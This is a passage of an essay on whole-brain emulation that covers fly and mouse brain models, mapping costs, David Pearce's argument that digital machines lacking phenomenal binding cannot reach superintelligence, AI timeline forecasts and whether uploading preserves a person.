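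A living fly can learn to avoid a smell that comes with an electric shock. Shiu and colleagues' model can't, because its synapses never change. It also leaves out the direct electrical connections between some neurons and the chemicals that put a hungry fly in a different state from a well-fed one. Newer maps will fill some gaps. In September 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reported a map of an adult male fly with more than 166,000 neurons. The map includes the nerve cord, so a future model could use the fly's own leg circuits. But a map made from dead tissue doesn't show how strongly each synapse acts or how it changes with experience.

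### Estimates for mice and people

Computing power matters more for larger brains, but work on the fly suggests that it is not the main obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no one has yet recorded every spike from at least 90% of an animal's neurons at once, in any species. Researchers very rarely have both recordings and a wiring map from the same animal. Without both, many different settings of a model can fit the data equally well.

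Computers are almost powerful enough to emulate a mouse brain. A mouse has about a thousandth as many synapses as a human, so the roadmap's method gives 10¹⁵ operations a second for spiking neurons and 10¹⁹ for neurons with compartments. The Fugaku model already covers the mouse cortex in detail, though it combines data from databases rather than copying one particular mouse. Mapping the brain is harder. Zanichelli and colleagues say the cost per neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the worm *C. elegans* to roughly $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 each, a mouse's 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion to map, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace.

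At the same price, a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. The price would have to fall to about ten cents per neuron to bring the total below $10 billion. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that the images would take up around a billion terabytes. Researchers would still have to infer how most of the neurons behaved from their structure, because nobody can record them all in a living person. Nobody yet knows how to make that inference reliably.

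The Allen Institute's *How Far Are We from Human Brain Simulation* (2026) estimates that emulating a fruit fly or a young zebrafish will take three to eight years, and a human a few decades. These estimates come from people who work on emulation, including one of Zanichelli's co-authors, and they depend on how quickly mapping gets cheaper. Software that traces neurons automatically has already made mapping much cheaper, so better AI could bring the dates forward. It would help less if emulating the fly turns out to require chemical detail that the maps don't contain, because researchers would then have to measure more in every brain, and the computing required could rise from 10¹⁸ operations a second towards 10²⁵.

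## Whether missing unity would keep an emulation from superintelligence

Someone who thinks that digital machines cannot unify experience may conclude that copying a brain into one will never produce a superintelligence. Pearce's version of this argument is spread over several essays, but it comes down to this:

1. Digital machines lack phenomenal binding.
2. General intelligence requires phenomenal binding.
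3. Brain emulations run on digital machines.
4. Emulation therefore cannot lead to superintelligence, which is a kind of general intelligence.

Pearce and supporters of IIT hold that digital machines must lack phenomenal binding, while functionalists deny it. Current emulation projects use digital machines, though a future one might use analog or quantum hardware. The argument against emulation as a route to superintelligence also assumes that general intelligence requires phenomenal binding, which could be false even if Pearce is right about computers. Kidneys clean blood with living cells, but a dialysis machine does it with a synthetic membrane. Similarly, brains might use unified experience for a job that something else could also do. For the argument to succeed, unified experience must do something that no digital machine could do without it in a reasonable time.

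### Pearce's reasons for tying ability to unity

Pearce told Vinding that a person whose neurons had only separate specks of experience would be helpless, unable to see 22 players on a football pitch or a pride of hungry lions approaching. He compares this to dreamless sleep, when the brain still processes a great deal of information but the sleeper would risk starving or being eaten.

Sleep is a poor test of what unified experience does, because a sleeping brain also responds less to the senses and sends fewer commands to the muscles. So a sleeper would be easy prey even if unified experience did nothing.

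Pearce's 2024 slides, *Full-Spectrum Superintelligence*, illustrate the power of phenomenal binding with disorders such as simultanagnosia, motion blindness, severe schizophrenia and integrative agnosia (trouble combining the parts of an object into a whole). These conditions can be devastating, but they disrupt the brain's information processing as well as the patient's experience, so they are good evidence that functional binding matters. Evidence about unity itself would have to come from someone who had lost it while their brain still processed information normally, and nobody could identify that patient by their behaviour.

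Pearce's more ambitious argument is about speed. He describes perception as a model of the surroundings, with hundreds of moving objects in it, that the brain runs only a few dozen milliseconds behind events. Infants have to master this before they can learn to speak. He thinks a classical computer that attempted it in an open environment would face an exponentially growing search and would be "grinding away until Doomsday".

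Considering every combination of what the objects might do next would indeed be hopeless. If each of 20 objects could do any of five things, there would be 5²⁰ combinations, or about 95 trillion. But a program can follow each object separately, which leaves 100 possibilities, and consider combinations only for objects close enough to affect one another. Brains must take shortcuts too. If Roelfsema is right, they match the features of new objects one object at a time.

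Pearce also thinks that understanding other people depends on unity. In his view, humans outdid other animals partly because they can simulate another person's point of view inside their own unified model of the world. A machine that couldn't do this would have to predict people's behaviour by solving the equations of quantum mechanics for their brains, which would take longer than the age of the universe. Human behaviour is also chaotic, and people react to predictions about themselves. If a machine tells Fred that he will walk to the bus stop, he can take a taxi to prove it wrong.

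Human forecasters also fail to predict chaotic systems and contrary people. And a machine can predict people without relying on physics, by working out what they believe and want from what they say and do. Pearce grants that software can predict a good deal from regularities in behaviour, including Fred's usual walk. He could reply that these regularities don't hold in unfamiliar situations. But an emulation wouldn't have to rely on them, because it would have a copy of whatever neural machinery the original person used to understand Fred.

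### The comparison with factoring

Pearce accepts the Church-Turing thesis, which says that a Turing machine can compute anything a step-by-step procedure can, but real computers have limited time and memory. He compares asking whether a Turing machine could run a human model of the world to asking whether it could factor 1,500-digit numbers in real time.

Factoring a number means finding smaller whole numbers that multiply to give it, as 3 and 5 give 15. The crudest method is to try every divisor up to the number's square root, which for a 1,500-digit number means up to about 10⁷⁵⁰ attempts. The best known classical methods are much faster but still far too slow at this size. A large enough quantum computer could do it efficiently, so the comparison fits Pearce's conjecture that the brain is a quantum computer.

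It holds, however, only if the brain's work is hard in the same way as factoring, which is the point in dispute. The work of emulating ordinary neurons grows roughly in proportion to the number of connections, whereas each extra qubit doubles the memory needed for an exact quantum simulation. Nobody has shown that perceiving a scene is like factoring rather than like the problems classical computers handle well, and human brains are also bad at factoring 1,500-digit numbers.

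In *Humans and Intelligent Machines*, Pearce considers a stronger thesis about efficiency, that if a physical device can compute something in polynomial time, a Turing machine can too. Polynomial time means that the time grows like a fixed power of the problem's size. He finds the thesis implausible and adds that even if it were true, nobody would have any idea how to program a unified self. That is a fair challenge to someone writing a mind from scratch, but emulation is supposed to avoid it by copying a brain that already works.

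Pearce himself says his case for the superiority of biological minds "isn't decisive". People could program or train machines to act capably without unified minds. He thinks it safest to be agnostic about whether robots will ever match human perception and social understanding in most open environments. He also told Vinding that engineers can use "workarounds" for a computer's inability to bind. If these workarounds ever let a machine do everything a person can do, general intelligence, as most people use the term, does not require phenomenal binding.

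### What an accurate copy would do

Suppose an emulation reproduces the output of every neuron, to within the brain's normal variability. Neurons control the muscles, so the copy would speak, write and act as the original would. If the original could design a bridge or talk a friend out of a bad marriage, so could the copy. It would perform equally well whether its experience was unified, split into a thousand fragments, or absent.

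Suppose that no digital emulation can reproduce those outputs, however carefully its makers model the cells. Then something missing from the model must affect when neurons fire, and experimenters could look for it by comparing real neurons with simulated ones. If they found it, it would be a real obstacle to emulation. They could try to overcome that obstacle by adding the missing physics to the model, and would fail only if the extra calculation took too long.

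Pearce separates the same two issues, whether a computer can emulate a brain's outward behaviour and whether it can emulate its experience. He admits that if it can emulate the behaviour, doubts about the experience may look like idle scepticism. He defends those doubts by pointing out that anyone with the written moves of one of Garry Kasparov's chess games can replay it without knowing how the pieces felt to the touch, or whether there were any pieces. The example illustrates well how a copy might lack experience, but it doesn't support his claim about intelligence, because the moves are just as strong without the pieces. An emulation could also respond to new moves as well as replay old ones.

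Pearce suspects that computers will fail to reproduce the full behaviour of conscious minds. This more or less follows from his rejection of epiphenomenalism, the view that experience has no effects. He argues that if experience had no effects, it couldn't cause people to talk and write about it. But he also believes that the equations of physics cover everything that happens. If so, unified experience can change behaviour only through physical events that those equations describe, and a computer that solved the right equations would get the behaviour right. His claim about intelligence therefore depends on whether brief quantum states alter spikes in ways that a classical model cannot reproduce with a practical amount of computation. Available estimates of how long such states last make that unlikely.

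In *How Philosophy of Mind can Shape the Future*, the philosophers Schneider and Mandik also expect a failure to be noticeable. They imagine surgeons gradually replacing a person's neurons with chips. They think that if a chip didn't support the part of consciousness that its brain area had supported, the person would report the loss or behave oddly, as people do after some brain injuries. If engineers tried for years and never eliminated these signs, that would be some evidence that silicon cannot support consciousness, though the chips might only lack an important function.

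Chalmers assumed that the chips would do everything the neurons did, but Schneider and Mandik regard this as an open question. They argue that a silicon part will always differ causally from the tissue it replaces. It surely will, but the only difference might be that it is heavier or warmer. If it sends the same signals at the same times, the rest of the brain cannot detect that some experience has gone.

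### Whether a copy without feelings would do anything

In *Everything and More*, Mandelbaum gives a different reason why an upload without experience might be less capable. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, so an upload that felt nothing might want nothing, and would then do nothing unless someone had designed it to pursue a goal. On many theories, nothing can have beliefs without desires, so the upload might not have beliefs either. A billion such uploads would be "giant calculators" that nobody knew how to direct.

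If the copy's neurons fire as the original's did, this can't happen. The copy will work, complain about its workload and ask for time off as the original would, so whether its states count as desires makes no practical difference.

Mandelbaum's worry is stronger against an emulation that copies only the wiring. Chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin change how neurons respond to their inputs, and they don't appear on a wiring diagram. In the worm *C. elegans*, such chemicals act on every neuron and synapse. Drugs can quickly make a person sleepy, calm or excited, probably without changing any connections. A model without this chemistry might well be listless, but its simulated neurons would also fire differently from the brain's. Its listlessness would show that the model lacked detail, and unified experience might still contribute nothing.

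### Pearce's predictions and the AI of 2026

In 2012 Pearce gave six requirements for full-spectrum superintelligence and asked which of them faster digital computers would bring closer. He was confident only about the last, the formal reasoning that IQ tests measure and that mathematics and programming depend on. He found the other five "murkier".

He would therefore have expected the recent successes in mathematics, at least in kind. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* reports that its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, in October 2026. This is formal reasoning at a very high level, and it does not affect his claims about perception.

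It slightly weakens his case for another item on his list, the ability to tell what is important from what is trivial. Pearce illustrated this ability by contrasting people who can name the weekday of any date with Grigori Perelman, who proved the Poincaré conjecture. A machine that proves the local smoothing conjecture looks more like Perelman. However, mathematicians had identified the problem as important decades earlier, so we can infer little from the proof about whether the models could have picked it out themselves.

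Perception, robotics and social reasoning are a fairer test. Pearce likes to compare AlphaDog, a four-legged robot, with a bumblebee, which copes far better with the world although its brain is the size of a sesame seed. He relates this to Moravec's paradox, the observation that chess and algebra are easy for computers, while things that toddlers do without thinking are hard. Pearce thinks the explanation will involve the binding problem. A more ordinary explanation is that the abilities to see and move evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while there has been very little time for an aptitude for algebra to evolve.

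Driverless taxis now carry passengers through ordinary traffic in several cities. Their digital computers track cars, cyclists and pedestrians in real time, which is much of what Pearce said would take until Doomsday. Their task is easier than a human driver's, because they keep to areas their operators have prepared for and staff can help remotely when a car gets stuck. The vision-language models that mix up crowded scenes are better evidence for Pearce, although the tests covered fairly small models, and in some tasks the errors fell when a model processed the objects one at a time.

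Given a story in which Ann moves Ben's book while he is out, a language model can predict that Ben will look for it in the old place. This is weak evidence of social reasoning, because the models were trained on many similar stories. Managing a team or negotiating a contract would be a much better test, because it requires judging, over weeks, what particular people want in situations that nobody has written about.

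This bears much more on whether general intelligence requires phenomenal binding than on whether emulation would work. A clumsy robot shows that its engineers haven't found a good method for moving about, but an emulation would use the brain's own method.

### What the word "superintelligence" includes

Full-spectrum superintelligence by definition requires phenomenally unified objects, so if digital machines lack phenomenal binding, they don't qualify, whatever they can do. The table applies all six requirements to an emulation that matches a person's neural activity but has no unified experience.

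| Pearce's requirement | What the emulation would manage |
|---|---|
| Unified objects of experience, and a real-time model of the surroundings | The model, but not the experience |
| A self, or something equivalent | It acts as one person, but no single subject has its experiences |
| Understanding other minds | It predicts and persuades people as well as the original did |
| Telling the important from the trivial | It makes the original's judgements, though Pearce would say nothing matters to it |
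| Exploring many kinds of consciousness | It describes and reasons about them as the original would, without having them |
| Formal reasoning | It reasons as well as the original |

In his 2024 slides, Pearce also defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) in the more usual way, as hypothetical software that radically surpasses all humans in most or all intellectual tasks. A later slide equates full-spectrum superintelligence with "Zombie ASI" plus neurochips plus genetically rewritten biological minds. Pearce therefore allows for a machine that is superintelligent in the ordinary sense but has no unified mind. Schneider and Mandik likewise think that if silicon cannot support consciousness, machines might still become vastly more intelligent than people without any inner experience.

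One substantial disagreement, about research into consciousness, remains after the change of definition. Pearce imagines a tribe of brilliant people who have all been blind from birth. One of them takes a drug that produces visual experiences and becomes convinced that they are hugely significant, but can't explain to the others what they are like. Pearce thinks digital machines are as cut off from all experience as the rest of the tribe is from visual experience. He thinks a mind that couldn't investigate such a basic feature of the world couldn't be superintelligent, just as a mind that couldn't grasp the second law of thermodynamics couldn't be.

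An emulation of a sighted person would be better placed than the blind tribe, because it would have the memories of someone who had seen. Researchers could simulate the effects of a new drug on its neurons and ask it what had changed. If the model included the relevant chemistry, the emulation would give the same kind of description as the original person, and scientists could use it in the same way. Pearce would object that nobody had undergone what it described. He may be right, but the kind of acquaintance with experience that the emulation would then lack would not help a rival researcher outdo it. Even if the emulation did fall short in this field, it could still count as a superintelligence, because the ordinary definition requires only that it exceed people in virtually all domains.

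### From one emulation to superintelligence

Once an emulation matched one person's intelligence, its owners could run it faster, copy it or edit it.

An emulation running at 1,000 times the speed of a brain would get through a year of thinking in under nine hours. This step depends most on parallel hardware, because a strictly serial machine couldn't even keep up with a human brain. Parallel machines are also still far too slow. The Fudan model took 65 seconds to simulate one second, so it would have to run 65,000 times faster to reach that speed. Even a fast emulation would have to wait for processes outside the computer, such as chemical reactions or clinical trials.

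Copies are useful only if they run at the same time. A single processor could run a thousand copies in turn, but each would run a thousand times slower, so together they would do no more thinking than one copy running alone. Giving each copy its own processor would help little if one second of thought still took 3.2 years. In practice, each copy would need its own parallel machine.

Even with enough hardware, running more copies of an emulation can't replace running one faster, because extra copies, like extra processors, can't shorten a chain of steps that depend on one another. Suppose a research project involves 100 years of work, and the longest chain of steps that must be done in order takes five years. By the bound that applies to parallel computers, a thousand copies wasting no time could finish in at most 100/1,000 + 5 = 5.1 years. One copy running 1,000 times faster would finish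 all 100 years of work in about five weeks. Copies of the same engineer would also tend to overlook the same mistakes.

Mandelbaum describes the usual plan as making an enormous number of cheap uploads and having them look for the breakthroughs that would lead to superintelligence. The plan works only if the uploads are willing to do this, and a copied person may not be.

Editing an emulation does not require parallel hardware in principle, since a program can change a synapse's strength on any machine. But checking whether the change helped means running the edited brain, and the single processor that takes 3.2 years to simulate one second would need about 280,000 years to simulate one day.

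It also isn't obvious what to edit. Without a theory of intelligence, the emulation's owners would have to guess. Pearce mentions an experiment in which mice with extra copies of the gene for the NR2B receptor learned better but were also more sensitive to pain. Experimenters with an emulation could try thousands of changes like this and undo the bad ones. Schneider and Mandik point to some likely targets, such as human attention, which handles only about seven items at a time, and the number of neurons, which is limited by the size of the skull. They also caution that more speed and more operations don't necessarily produce a higher kind of intelligence.

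If an edit made an emulation more intelligent than its makers, progress might accelerate. Chalmers, whom Schneider and Mandik quote, reasoned that a machine more intelligent than people would be better than people at designing machines, and so could design one more intelligent than itself. Its successor could do the same. Pearce accepts that greater intelligence improves the ability to design intelligent systems, but he expects humans to benefit too, by using AI to edit their own genes and brains.

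Running an emulation faster, copying it and changing it are operations on a program. If the emulation behaves as the original brain did, these operations will work equally well whether or not it has a unified experience.

### AI that does not start from a brain

Emulation may not be the first route to produce a superintelligence. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI able to replace a company's best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

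Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on a report by METR, an organisation that studies AI capabilities. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. They then extended several trends, most of which reached the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

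Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of this much acceleration by November. Forecasts that change this much because of one report could change back. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

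Emulation looks much further off. In 2014, Sandberg estimated a 50% chance of it by 2064, and the Allen Institute recently estimated that a human brain was a few decades away. Even if the AI forecasts are ten years too early, AI would still probably come first. A superintelligence might then help people build the first human emulations.

AI of this kind would also test Pearce's argument before any emulation could. An AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks would nearly meet the ordinary definition of superintelligence, and it would run on digital hardware. It would show that either digital machines can have phenomenal binding or general intelligence doesn't require it, and Pearce's argument would fail in both cases. Lifland and colleagues equate this level of ability with automating all white-collar work, which would test social reasoning thoroughly but physical skill hardly at all.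 If AI kept improving at mathematics for many years but stayed poor at dealing with people and unfamiliar places, that would be some evidence for Pearce's argument.

### Uploading as a way to survive

A missing subject may not matter to someone who wants to use an emulation as an engineer, but it would defeat the purpose for someone who hopes to live on as an emulation. Current scanning methods destroy the brain, so if nobody has the copy's experiences, the patient has died and been replaced by a convincing imitation. Scattered fragments of experience would not change this, because none of them would be the experience of a person. Schneider and Mandik warn that uploading might prove to be "a very expensive form of suicide". In the worst case they imagine, all humans upload and only other animals are left to feel anything.

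People might take one of two attitudes to uploading. The cautious refuse to upload until someone has confirmed that consciousness survives the process. Others show what Mandik calls metaphysical daring, and upload without confirmation, betting that it does. Mandik points out that daring people would make many more copies of themselves, as backups, and so might outnumber the cautious in the long run, even if their consciousness had not survived uploading.

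A unified experience would not be enough for survival either. In Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, Jake Sullivan has his brain scanned without damage to escape a tumour, but wakes on the operating table in the same body. Even if the copy is fully conscious, Jake still has the tumour. Mandik is open to the idea that a mind is like a novel, which remains one story however many copies are printed. Schneider replies that minds exist at particular times and places and have effects, whereas stories and programs, as abstract things, do not. *Everything and More* adds that a copy made from wiring alone might lack the original person's calm or energy, which many people consider part of who they are.

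If an accurate emulation behaves as its original would, people considering uploading could not find out whether experience survives by asking those who had already uploaded. Every earlier upload would say that the procedure worked and that the whole room appears to it in a single view, whether or not it experiences anything. Asking would be a sensible precaution, though, if Schneider and Mandik are right that lost experience would show in behaviour.
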